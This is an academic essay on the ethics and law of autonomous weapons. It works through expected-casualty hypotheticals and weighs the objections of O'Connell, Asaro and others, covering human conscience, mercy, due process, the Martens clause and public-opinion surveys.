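In a hypothetical case, enemy artillery at the edge of a village is shelling a town and will kill ten more civilians there if nobody stops it. A commander has three weapons, each of which would silence the guns without serious danger to her own side. She expects a crewed airstrike to kill four villagers, an autonomous weapon to kill two, and a supervised weapon, whose operator must approve each target, to kill one.

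Her duty is to use the supervised weapon, because the autonomous one would kill one more person on average and achieve nothing extra. If she compared only the first two options, she would wrongly conclude that she had to use the autonomous weapon. If her troops could surround the gunners and capture them in time without hurting anyone, that would be even better than using the supervised weapon.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy will jam the supervised weapon's radio link. If this happens, the weapon does nothing and the guns kill ten people in the town. The expected number of civilian deaths becomes:

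0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

The autonomous weapon needs no link, so its figure is still two, and it is now the least harmful of the three. With these numbers, it does better than the supervised weapon whenever the chance of jamming is above about 11%.

But she may be able to try the supervised weapon first and send the autonomous one only if the link fails. If a failed attempt caused no delay, the expected number of deaths would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is lower than if she sent the autonomous weapon immediately. Sending the autonomous weapon first would be better only if the delay after a failed attempt would cause more than one additional death on average. So jamming creates a duty to start with the autonomous weapon only if the commander also has no time for a second attempt or no second weapon to send.

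This conclusion depends on the estimate of two deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weapon will mistake villagers around a tractor for a gun crew and kill thirty of them, and that it otherwise works as expected. The expected number of deaths is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, so the crewed airstrike is better even if the supervised weapon is useless. Herbach's worry about gauging the risk matters so much because a small chance of a very bad mistake can outweigh the lives that the weapon usually saves, and a few successful tests would not reveal that chance.

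Defenders have even fewer alternatives against an incoming salvo, because they can't capture the rockets or wait for a better moment. Suppose ten rockets will hit the town over the next twenty seconds, and an operator needs four seconds to approve each shot, so can stop at most five. Heyns lists an American system, C-RAM, that can automatically destroy incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. If a gun like this could hit all ten in automatic mode without endangering anyone nearby, leaving it under human control would let at least five through. The defender would then have the same duty to switch on automatic mode as the captain of a ship under missile attack.

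But that gun shoots only at rockets. The weapon in the jamming case aims at people, so that case is a better test of whether killing with an autonomous weapon can be a duty. The commander also has more reason to doubt her estimate there, because the weapon has to tell gunners from villagers.

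## O'Connell's objection that a human must decide close to the moment of death

In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), O'Connell argues that a person must judge whether a killing is necessary, and must do so close to the time of the death. Her objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. She thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, and recalls that people once said no computer could beat a human at chess. The commander in the jamming case expects an autonomous weapon to kill two villagers, and for O'Connell it would make little difference if that estimate were exactly right.

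### From necessity to timing

O'Connell starts from the premise that killing is lawful only when necessary. In peacetime, police may use lethal force only to save a life in immediate danger. A state may go to war to defend itself against a significant armed attack or with the authority of the UN Security Council. She traces these rules to Augustine and Aquinas, who saw peace as normal and violence as needing special justification. Within a war, she thinks necessity must be settled before the rules on distinction and proportionality apply. It determines whether soldiers may kill enemy combatants without warning or may use only the force allowed to police.

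She then argues that judging necessity takes conscience. A president or soldier who has the legal right to kill still has to decide whether doing so is moral, and on rare occasions conscience may require someone to defy the law. She doubts that anyone can program conscience, common sense or intuition. Even if someone could, she would not let the machine decide, because it can't form a criminal intention and so nobody could hold it accountable.

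Finally, O'Connell argues that someone must exercise conscience about the killing itself. A person who wrote the program months ago was not judging whether this particular death is necessary today. She concludes that a human must make the ultimate decision "at or very near the time of the lethal impact".

The conclusion depends on whether the attack as a whole or each death has to be necessary. A commander can judge the necessity of an attack before launch, and a delay matters only if the situation changes. Judging the necessity of each death requires somebody to consider each target. O'Connell leans towards requiring this and cites ICRC guidance in support. But according to the passage she quotes, necessity is likely to add little to the other rules in large battles between well-equipped armies, and to matter more where an army controls the area and pursues selected individuals, as in an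 occupation.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) write that important states and commentators largely rejected the ICRC's view that soldiers must use the least harmful means against legitimate targets. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, give military necessity little or no independent role in deciding whether an autonomous weapon is lawful. O'Connell's first premise therefore strongly supports requiring a human decision close to the moment of death when soldiers are hunting one suspect in a town they occupy, but supports it much less when two tank armies meet in a desert.

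### The treaty she proposes

O'Connell wants a treaty that bans removing humans too far from the "kill chain". It would require a human to make any near-time decision to use offensive lethal force against people or property. She admits that a limit on the time between decision and death would be a new kind of arms control, and that a computer program is a less tangible thing to ban than a landmine. She thinks negotiations might help create customary law even if they produced no treaty.

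O'Connell's precedent for acting early is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone used them. Schmitt and Thurnher call it the only contemporary example of a ban on a weapon that nobody had yet fielded. They add that armies gave up very little, because lasers that blind people temporarily can generally do the same job. States would give up far more by banning autonomous weapons.

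O'Connell leaves it to experts to set how long the gap between decision and death may be. She suggests that the time required might vary with the target, "more for a single enemy combatant, less for a squadron of attack drones". She presumably means time for a person to think, because it would make no sense to allow a longer gap when the target is a human being.

She also wants states to modify intercontinental missiles. A human decides to launch one, but nobody can stop it during the many minutes before it lands. Her treaty might push states to develop a way to abort a strike.

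This proposal requires less than her principle does. If an officer can abort a missile but does nothing, the last decision anyone made to kill was the decision to launch. An abort switch therefore puts a human on the loop rather than in it. If that is enough for a nuclear missile, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon with a working recall link would be unacceptable, as long as somebody is watching and has time to use the link.

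### Weapons that learn

Nine years later, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), O'Connell put more weight on unpredictability. She describes systems that keep learning and whose own programmers can't explain how they reach decisions. In her example, a weapon programmed to attack members of the Islamic State learns to attack anti-government protesters in Iran. Much of the data about the protesters could resemble data about the original targets, because the Iranian government calls the protesters terrorists and watches, detains and executes them.

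She also warns that a weapon that can decide where and when to attack might start a war by striking a state that has not attacked anyone. Carefully avoiding civilians would not justify such an attack, because the state that sent the weapon would have had no right to use force. Most of the debate ignores this danger. The UN talks in Geneva, for example, deal with how armies use weapons once a war has begun.

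Both dangers are real for a weapon that can roam anywhere and rewrite its own limits. O'Connell assumes that learning can override any restriction in the original program, but a weapon can't learn to travel farther than its fuel allows, and engineers can freeze its software before launch. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that a weapon's limits will usually stay fixed after launch. A munition with a five-mile range and a fixed list of tank types could still hit the wrong vehicle, but it is unlikely to start a war with a distant country.

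O'Connell writes that even if engineers solved the problem of unpredictability, the missing human conscience would be "an insurmountable barrier". She bases this on natural law, the tradition that some moral principles bind everyone whatever governments agree. In her view, the prohibition on force and the basic protections of the laws of war belong to natural law, so no new treaty or interpretation can weaken them. She concludes that autonomous weapons are already illegal, and that a treaty would mainly educate the people who build and buy them.

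Most lawyers could doubt this conclusion without rejecting natural law. They can accept that unnecessary killing is always wrong and still question whether natural law specifies how recently a human must have decided to kill. Even Shany and Shereshevsky, who want human control to be required, find no explicit requirement in the laws of war. They think human rights law offers more support for one, but would prefer that states write new rules.

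For a practical standard, O'Connell turns to the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who sets four conditions for meaningful human control. The person must:

- be fully aware of the context and situation of the specific attack;
- be able to notice an unexpected change in circumstances;
- keep the power to suspend or abort the attack;
- have time to deliberate on its significance.

O'Connell says that requiring this much human involvement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. The requirement would also rule out some weapons that nobody calls autonomous. A pilot who launches an AMRAAM from radar data, for example, is hardly aware of the full situation around the target. O'Connell might welcome that result, since she wants to change intercontinental missiles too, but it would make air forces less willing to accept her treaty.

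### Deciding in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that humans still make the decisions that require judgment, only earlier, and that the machine just checks whether the situation is within the limits they set. Someone first has to decide how much doubt about a target, or how much expected harm to civilians, will stop the weapon from attacking, and express those limits as numbers. A commander then has to decide whether the limits suit the place where the weapon is going. Ideally, the commander could adjust them, for example to demand more certainty in an area where the enemy has not been active.

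O'Connell answers that "temporal distance from the kill decision is the critical issue". She thinks most people would agree that a human who programmed a computer to kill is no longer meaningfully involved in an operation that takes place months or years later. She says Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the human input could come long before the attack but fail to address the implications.

The accusation is a little unfair, because they themselves call time a "particularly critical issue." They write that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it. For example, an army might program a weapon after studying people's daily movements in an area, and those movements may have changed by the time the weapon attacks.

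Schmitt and Thurnher still disagree with O'Connell about why delay is bad. They treat it as a source of risk that a commander can estimate and sometimes accept. O'Connell also objects that delay leaves nobody exercising their conscience when the killing happens, which she considers a loss even if nothing has changed since the human decided.

The risk depends more on how much could have changed since the human decision, and whether anyone would know about it, than on how much time has passed. A weapon might wait outside a sealed bunker for a week without anything relevant happening, while another might enter a crowded street thirty seconds after launch and encounter a school class. Time is also a poor measure of how far conscience was involved, since a soldier who shoots at a sudden movement has decided at the last moment without reflecting. A treaty could still use a time limit, because inspectors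 can agree on how much time has passed.

### When a last look makes the decision worse

MacIntosh replies to O'Connell that someone who reconsiders a strike may replace a good decision with a bad one. He is right about any strike where mistaken aborts would do more harm than justified aborts would prevent.

Sharkey's conditions help O'Connell answer many of the examples raised against her view. An exhausted operator with a blurred picture and three seconds to decide doesn't meet them, because the operator is not fully aware of the situation and has no time to deliberate. O'Connell never asked for a human decision made in those circumstances, and she can say that no attack should go ahead unless someone can assess the situation properly.

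That answer is easy to accept when the attack can wait, but more people may die when it can't. In the jamming case, O'Connell would presumably have the commander send the crewed aircraft, whose pilot decides shortly before the bombs fall, and four villagers would die instead of two. If the commander had no crewed aircraft, obeying her rule could mean letting the guns kill ten people in the town.

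A few of MacIntosh's cases meet Sharkey's conditions and still end badly by MacIntosh's standards. An operator may see everything clearly, have ten minutes to think, and call off a justified strike because she can't bear to go through with it. MacIntosh would say she gave in to temptation and abandoned a good plan, while O'Connell would say her conscience rightly stopped her. Neither can prove the other wrong by citing her feelings, because they first have to settle whether the strike was necessary.

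If only some last looks are valuable, O'Connell can't claim that one is always required, but she could make a weaker claim about the burden of proof. MacIntosh wants evidence in advance that the commander may learn something new before he accepts the drawbacks of letting the commander reconsider. O'Connell could instead require a last look unless there is evidence that the commander won't learn anything new. Her approach makes more sense for a weapon that hunts people in an inhabited area, because surprises are common there and nobody can undo a death. A ship's crew that has tracked a missile on the open sea can usually provide the evidence she would ask for.

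Under this weaker claim, though, a human's last look is valuable because it prevents bad killings, so a commander may skip it when it would prevent none. O'Connell originally argued that a killing is lawful only if a human decides on it close to the moment of death. Her exception conflicts with that argument, which would allow none.

### The exception for defensive weapons

O'Connell writes that defensive weapons such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, would arguably be allowed "greater automaticity", as long as they operate on the state's own territory or on the high seas. Iron Dome can work automatically within limits its operators set, though a human can intervene.

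O'Connell's treaty protects property as well as people, and her exception is for defensive weapons, whether they are aimed at people or at objects. As she words it, the exception could cover an automatic gun that shoots down crewed bombers, or even a robot that guards a border by shooting at intruders. Both machines would kill people without a human decision close to the time. An exception only for shooting down rockets may not weaken her objection, because destroying a rocket doesn't require anybody to decide on a death.

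She could defend this by saying that an incoming attack already shows that force is necessary and leaves little for conscience to judge. That is a good reason, but it means people can sometimes decide in advance that force is necessary in a whole class of situations. MacIntosh's gun on an aircraft carrier would be an example, and it also operates on the high seas. O'Connell and MacIntosh would then disagree mainly about whether the need for force is ever as clear in an offensive attack.

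O'Connell could instead limit the exception to targets with nobody on board. That would preserve her principle, but a ship attacked by more crewed aircraft than its operators can handle would not be allowed to switch its guns to automatic. She says only that "these sorts of issues need expert input", so she may not have meant to commit to either version.

### The freedom to spare someone

A last look may also be valuable when there is no mistake to correct. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He said this was partly because he was a poor shot, but also because he had come to shoot "Fascists" and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

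The soldier was a lawful target. Michael Walzer retells this story and several like it in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky base their case against autonomous weapons on these stories. They assume for the sake of argument that machines will follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, but they point out that those laws permit soldiers to kill legitimate targets and never oblige them to. Unlike a soldier, an autonomous weapon that has found a lawful target within its instructions can't decline to kill it.

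This could lead to more killing. Soldiers have never attacked every target the law allows, and Shany and Shereshevsky fear that tireless machines would. They quote a 2017 article in which Heyns warned that machines using force to the full extent of the law would take lives that human restraint would have saved. But commanders can order a machine to do less than the law allows. Schmitt and Thurnher expect them to set stricter limits than the law requires, much as they already do for soldiers. For example, an army could forbid its weapons to attack soldiers who are running away. That would spare many people, but the army would have to anticipate a case like that of the soldier Orwell spared, who was holding up his trousers, for a machine to spare him too.

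Alex Leveringhaus's objection applies even if the machines are restrained. The abstract of his *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) describes the machines as executors of decisions that their human programmers have made. He agrees with Schmitt and Thurnher on this point, but he objects to artificial agency replacing human agency when the decision is carried out. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he says the machine lacks "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". The programmer might have changed her mind if she had been there.

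People often express this concern in terms of compassion. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies that anyone who counts the times soldiers showed compassion must also count the times they deliberately killed civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this problem by valuing choice itself, even a choice made on "sheer whim". This doesn't fully answer Heller, because the freedom to ignore orders out of pity also lets a soldier ignore them out of hatred.

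An army could use a weapon that fires only when its program classifies the target as lawful and a human also agrees. The human could then spare anyone but could not use that weapon to murder someone the program recognized as a prisoner. Their argument supports this arrangement better than it supports leaving everything to soldiers. The arrangement requires a person in the loop with enough time to refuse.

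Shany and Shereshevsky also say that autonomous weapons make the outcome of a battle feel predetermined, whereas O'Connell objects that nobody can predict what they will do. Both can be right. If a weapon spared one target in ten at random, nobody would know who was going to live, but nobody would have chosen to spare them either. So uncertainty alone can't be what makes the human decision valuable.

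They add that the person under attack loses the hope that somebody will relent. This is the weaker half of their argument, since people killed by a sniper or a missile often never know they are in danger. MacIntosh also thinks hope can make things worse. Someone who pleads with a human killer may feel anguish that the killer could show pity and won't, while death by machine might be more like dying in an earthquake. He accepts that others would feel differently.

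### Does anyone have a right to mercy?

The main counterargument is that nobody is entitled to be spared. Leveringhaus himself accepts in his 2022 chapter, following Walzer's account of war, that combatants have no moral claim against their enemies not to be killed in combat. Mercy goes beyond what anyone can claim, and the philosopher William Ransome, discussing criminal punishment, defines it as exacting a lighter penalty than justice dictates. If the soldier Orwell spared had no right to mercy, an army that sends a machine in Orwell's place deprives the soldier of nothing he was entitled to.

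That shows that the machine doesn't violate the soldier's rights, but something of value may still be lost, because many good acts, such as forgiving a debt, can't be demanded by anyone. Leveringhaus suggested in 2016 that the problem raises a wider question about the role of rights in the ethics of war.

Mercy is also easier to justify in Orwell's case than in a courtroom. Ransome sees a conflict between mercy and justice because a merciful judge gives a criminal less punishment than he deserves, but the man with the trousers had not been convicted of anything. The same difference limits how far Nussbaum's *Equity and Mercy* (1993) applies to war. In the example MacIntosh takes from it, the would-be killer changes her mind about what justice requires. Most killing in war doesn't depend on what the enemy deserves, so a soldier can decline to shoot without changing his mind about that.

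Sparing an enemy in war can endanger other people. If the running man was carrying orders to shell Orwell's trench, sparing him could have led to the deaths of several of Orwell's friends. They had a claim to be protected, so Orwell would not have been free to spare him. The freedom to refrain therefore matters most when a killing is lawful but little depends on it. MacIntosh's argument for a duty is strongest in the cases where this freedom matters least, such as shooting down a salvo that is about to hit a town.

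Some soldiers may have a moral claim to be spared that the law ignores. If a reluctant conscript is not morally liable to be killed, justice could require sparing him, and the argument that nobody has a right to mercy would not apply. A soldier at close range might notice that an enemy is terrified and trying not to fight, but from a mile away he would usually have no more information about this than the machine.

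Shany and Shereshevsky accept that the freedom to refrain could be outweighed if autonomous weapons performed dramatically better than people and considerably reduced suffering. They also accept that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken part of their case, though they see few signs that any state plans to build one. By their standard, a machine's lack of conscience is a serious objection but not, as O'Connell holds, an insurmountable one. They don't say how many lives would be enough to outweigh it, so their argument doesn't settle whether saving two villagers would justify the commander in the jamming case sending the autonomous weapon instead of the crewed aircraft.

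## Asaro's objection that the decision to kill may not be delegated

Suppose an officer studies an enemy headquarters for an hour, concludes that attacking it is lawful, and launches a slow missile that will arrive the next morning. O'Connell would worry about the delay, but Asaro's objection would hardly apply, because a person judged that particular attack. He objects to letting a machine make the judgment, no matter how soon after activation it does so.

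Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that states and individuals must not give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a human determines that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". He derives this duty from the human rights to life and to due process. A state may override the right to life only under limited conditions, so someone must determine whether they hold. Asaro understands due process as the right to question the rules and whether they fit one's circumstances, and to appeal to human understanding. He thinks nobody can make that appeal to a program, so an official who lets a program decide whether to kill someone denies that person due process, even if the program gets the answer right.

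The duty also covers police, border guards and prison guards. Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about deportation, eviction or health care.

This argument is harder to apply in war, because a sniper's target gets no hearing. There, Asaro can ask only that someone consider whether the killing is legitimate, which he thinks the laws of war already require. His example is the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. Their act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering his neighbours doesn't meet the last condition, but an observer can recognise this only by understanding why he is shooting. Asaro concludes that the laws of war impose a duty to deliberate rather than prescribe a calculation,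 and that they presuppose human combatants who can deliberate.

These laws do presuppose humans, but their drafters had nobody else to address. A traffic law that tells "the driver" to keep a proper lookout also presupposes a human, and that doesn't settle whether self-driving cars are legal. Schmitt and Thurnher would add that a commander deliberates when she sets a weapon's limits. On Asaro's account, though, she has only written a rule, and somebody still has to judge whether it fits the situation the weapon encounters.

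MacIntosh replies that a suitably programmed machine might listen to someone who tries to talk his way out, refer his case to a human, or just kill him, as a human might. But a police officer who shoots a suspect without listening has usually done wrong, so people's occasional failure to listen doesn't show that they have no duty to. And a machine that refers difficult cases to a person is doing what Asaro wants in those cases.

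### How a correct killing can be arbitrary

Asaro writes that killing is legitimate only if it isn't arbitrary, and that nobody can guarantee this without human control, supervision and responsibility. If "arbitrary" means random, this is strange, because a program can apply the same criteria every time, while soldiers under human control sometimes kill on a whim.

Asaro's claim makes more sense if it is about how the decision to kill is made. If a judge convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin, the man can still complain that nobody weighed the evidence. Asaro thinks a lawful target killed by a machine has a similar complaint.

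But a well-made weapon is more like a speed camera than a coin, because it applies a rule that people wrote in advance. Most people tolerate speed cameras, partly because a driver can contest the fine afterwards. Someone the weapon has killed can't contest the decision, which is a good reason to want a person to make the judgment beforehand.

This reason is strongest at a checkpoint or during an arrest, where the person could explain himself and the explanation could matter. It is weaker in open battle, where soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces. A gunner who fires at a distant soldier may know only that the soldier wears an enemy uniform and hasn't surrendered. If the gunner considers only those two facts, the soldier loses little due process when a machine checks them equally well.

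### Artillery, mines and missile defence

Asaro asks for a human decision in each *use of force*. He accepts drones that fire guided missiles, since people still control each decision to target and fire. Artillery also meets his requirement, even though a gunner who shells a line of trees rarely knows who is under them. So Asaro can't mean literally that a human must decide about every life, because that would rule out most artillery.

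Mines fail Asaro's test because nobody decides anything when one explodes. Asaro calls them precursors of autonomous weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, but to be consistent, Asaro would also have to reject mines that blow up crewed tanks. MacIntosh's remote power installation would also fail the test, even if the army had arranged to switch its weapon off when the war ended.

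Like O'Connell's principle, Asaro's doesn't obviously forbid machines from shooting down missiles. He would leave treaty negotiators to decide borderline cases, such as anti-ballistic missile defences and reactive armour, which explodes outward when a shell hits a tank. Reactive armour can kill soldiers standing beside the tank. If a treaty exempted it because no human could react in time, the need for speed would sometimes excuse an automated killing, and MacIntosh could ask why it wouldn't excuse others.

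A harder case is a commander who believes enemy tanks are hidden in an orchard. She can shell the orchard, or release a munition that searches it for two minutes and attacks only tanks. Either way, she has decided to use force in that place at that time. The shells may well kill a farmer, and the munition is more likely to spare him. But because the munition selects its own target, it is an autonomous weapon by Asaro's definition, and his treaty would ban it. It is hard to identify any judgment she would exercise in shelling the orchard but not in releasing the munition.

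If the munition could instead roam a province for a week, she could not have considered most of the places it might strike. Judgment at activation therefore seems to be enough when the area and time are small enough for one person to consider everything the weapon might hit, but it becomes less adequate as they grow. Asaro could accept this and keep much of what he cares about, but he would have to give up the claim that automating the choice of target always makes a weapon illegitimate.

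### Better advice for human decision-makers

Asaro was partly answering Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive in small steps. They considered a ban unworkable, and ethically questionable because precise weapons could protect civilians.

Asaro replies that inventing a technology doesn't force anyone to adopt it. If each small step looks acceptable, that is a reason to set a limit before the steps add up to something unacceptable. An early ban would also direct research money towards systems that help people make better decisions. In 2012 he argued that the weapons did not yet exist, but that states could still ban them if they did. In his view, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons but made them harder to sell profitably and to use without consequences.

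Asaro considers the objection that a ban would be immoral if autonomous weapons saved lives. He replies, much as one can reply to Arkin, that a remote operator is out of danger too. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would insist that it advise the soldier, even if it were measurably better at making the decision alone.

An adviser is useful only if someone has the time and the communications to take its advice. When the radio link fails in the jamming case, Asaro's principle commits him, like O'Connell, to sending the crewed aircraft despite the extra deaths. Asaro denies that any end is desirable enough to justify every means.

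The American war against Iran has since provided an example of machine advice. The Pentagon's Maven system ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to a Military Times reporter quoted in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). Officials say a human always makes the decision. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told a congressional hearing that the Pentagon had reported striking more than 3,000 targets in the first week. That is about one every three and a half minutes.

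Many officers can work at the same time, so the rate doesn't prove that any of them hurried. But Asaro had warned that someone who approves a stream of targets without enough time or information "may be no better than an automaton". His requirements resemble Sharkey's, with training and accountability added, and he considers it unethical to design a system that prevents people from meeting them. Software that both chooses the target and drafts the legal case makes it easier for an officer to agree without thinking. An army that wanted to follow Asaro's proposal would have to give its officers time to disagree, even when this slowed the attack.

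### Law that nobody has written yet

If the laws of war don't clearly forbid autonomous weapons, the Martens clause might do so. It began as a diplomatic compromise at The Hague in 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty that set out the rights of occupying armies, but smaller states thought it didn't protect their people enough. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the deadlock with a clause under which custom, humanity and the public conscience would protect people in cases the treaty didn't cover.

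Asaro bases an argument on the Martens Clause in a 2016 chapter, *Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause*. In MacIntosh's summary, Asaro argues that the law requires respect for public morality even before anyone has codified it, and that states should write meaningful human control of weapons into law because public morality includes that expectation. Sousa e Silva (2016), in *Book Review*, reports that Asaro thinks humanitarian law already opposes any use of robots in war without such control.

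Whether public morality can bind states before it is codified depends on how one reads the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still applies in cases treaties don't cover. The jurist Antonio Cassese took the middle position that states should interpret doubtful rules in line with humanity and the public conscience. On a broad reading, the public conscience is itself a source of law, so a weapon that offends it is illegal. Asaro's claim that humanitarian law already opposes these weapons would be easiest to defend on the broad reading.

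The United States told the UN talks in 2015 that the Martens Clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular ...". In a 2018 report, Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes the clause's words about humanity and conscience redundant. The ban on blinding lasers, which O'Connell cites as a precedent, fits a more modest view, that public conscience can help persuade states to make law but is not itself law. Critics had called the lasers abhorrent to the conscience of humanity before states agreed to the ban in 1995, and this helped to persuade them. The more modest view would still support Asaro's call for a treaty.

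His other premise is that public morality expects meaningful human control. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, quotes him as saying that there is "already an emerging norm" to this effect. But her paper *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) explains that the phrase is popular partly because it is vague. One state might take it to require human approval of each action, another a human veto, and a third only human programming, a requirement autonomous weapons already meet.

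Crootof also thinks human control may add to the existing rules protecting civilians but must not undermine them. This view would count against insisting on the crewed aircraft in the jamming case.

The norm may have weakened since 2016. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a US Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. But Mother Jones reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured senators in May that "AI is not making lethal decisions". He evidently expected them to object if it were, which is some evidence that the norm survives, at least as something officials have to affirm.

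### What surveys have found

Asaro distinguishes the public conscience from public opinion because conscience involves feeling bound by a moral duty. He still thinks surveys can help show which way the public conscience leans.

The 2018 Human Rights Watch report collects several early surveys. The newer ones cited here are all American. In 2025, Gallup asked about developing autonomous weapons. On February 25, 2026, Morning Consult ran a survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, followed in March with its *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026).

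| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | Americans | The "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics initiative, 2015 | Over 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using them | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Using them | 56% opposed |
| Belgian survey, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban them | 60% yes, 23% no |
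| Gallup, 2025 | Americans | Whether the US should develop them | 48% opposed, 39% in favour |
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 US adults | Researching or deploying AI-controlled weapons | 49% for research without deployment, 21% for deployment |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | About 2,200 Americans | Safeguards against AI mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | 43% definitely, 23% probably |

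Many people oppose autonomous weapons, but fewer share Asaro's reason. In the 2015 survey, 34% of respondents rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The other opponents cited problems such as unreliability or the risk that the weapons would spread. Asaro's objection would still apply to a reliable weapon, but these opponents might accept one.

The wording also matters. The March 2026 question combined autonomous weapons with domestic surveillance, so someone who worried only about surveillance might have answered yes. According to Rocco's *New Poll*, 75% in the same poll agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" rather than being left entirely to AI. Schmitt and Thurnher could agree too, since they count judgment exercised before launch as human judgment.

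Support changes with the circumstances. When Gallup asked about other nations developing the weapons first, 53% wanted the United States to develop them. In survey experiments published in 2016 as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz had similarly found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

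These shifts are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that delegating the decision to kill is always wrong, though they don't show that people lack a moral conviction. Someone can think a weapon is wrong and still want her country to have it as a deterrent, and Gallup asked about development rather than killing.

### Whether public opinion can settle the question

Rob Sparrow, a philosopher who founded a committee for robot arms control with Asaro and two others, doubts that polls can reveal the public conscience. In a 2017 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, he notes that the relevant public is the whole world, that answers depend on wording, and that few people know enough about the weapons. The last point still holds. Mother Jones reports that only 8% of Americans in a September 2026 poll had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the Iran war.

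Human Rights Watch puts more weight on experts, including the thousands of AI researchers who signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban. But these researchers chose to sign, so we can't infer from their number what experts in general think. Sparrow is also suspicious of weapons experts, because many have close ties to the military and are citizens of the powerful states developing the weapons.

Sparrow proposes that the public conscience is whatever conclusion emerges from open, inclusive debate in which people have to give reasons. This is a more credible source of law than a poll. But nobody can say when such a debate has finished, and Sparrow doesn't try to show that it has already led people to condemn autonomous weapons.

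Even a clear public verdict would settle at most whether the weapons are lawful. Majorities have approved of terrible things, and Asaro would presumably keep his objection if the next survey went against him, because his argument from due process doesn't depend on what most people think. If the public conscience made the weapons illegal, a commander would have a further moral reason not to use them, since people generally ought to obey the laws of war. MacIntosh could still say that saving enough lives outweighs that reason, but he would then be defending a duty to break the law.

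### Whether Asaro only asserts his premises

MacIntosh complains that the positions of O'Connell and Asaro "have not been argued for in depth" and that it is unclear what could support them. *Fire and Forget* cites only one work by Asaro, his 2016 chapter. The complaint is largely unfair to his 2012 article, which argues at length that the laws of war require interpretation and uses the ICRC's guidance to show how much. Asaro also anticipates MacIntosh's choice between a bad human and a good robot, since his advisory systems offer a third option, a decent human advised by the robot.

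The complaint is fairer about Asaro's step from "the law needs judgment" to "only a human may judge", for which he gives two reasons. The first is that no known program could weigh contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. That was easier to defend in 2012 than it is now, when language models routinely produce arguments for both sides of a case. The second, which doesn't depend on technology, is that human judgment is part of what justice is, so no machine could replace it however well it performed. But he supports this mostly by saying that a system of justice for humans must rely on human reason, which is very close to his conclusion.

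Sparrow partly agrees with MacIntosh. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concludes that the theoretical case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics suppose, but still strong enough to support a ban.

Asaro has a better argument in his account of military command. He argues that a commander may delegate the authority to kill to a subordinate only because the subordinate is a responsible human, and that she must still oversee him. MacIntosh sees nothing philosophically new in delegating to robots, because law and morality already regulate how people delegate tasks to agents they don't directly control. In *Fire and Forget* he adds that a commander might permissibly delegate to a soldier who could lose his mind, or to a machine with a comparable flaw, if the danger is small enough relative to the expected good.

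MacIntosh treats the soldier and the machine as two sources of risk. Asaro thinks they differ in kind, because the soldier takes on a duty to judge whether each killing is legitimate and a machine can't have duties. A low error rate doesn't answer that objection. MacIntosh may accept part of it, since he says in his longer draft that robots could take part in some elements of law and morality only once they became persons. If judging whether a rule fits a particular case is one of those elements, he and Asaro agree that today's machines can't do it, but disagree about whether someone always has to make that judgment.

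## Heyns's objection that killing by machine violates human dignity

Heyns agrees with Asaro that a machine must not decide whether to kill, and adds that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asks whether machines can target people properly and whether they should target people at all.

Heyns judges whether machines are capable enough by comparing them with human soldiers rather than requiring perfection. He imagines a version of Turing's test in which experts study the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine carried out. Machines that consistently match or beat humans would pass. In 2017 he thought this was possible only in limited settings, but he expected the number of settings to grow as technology improved.

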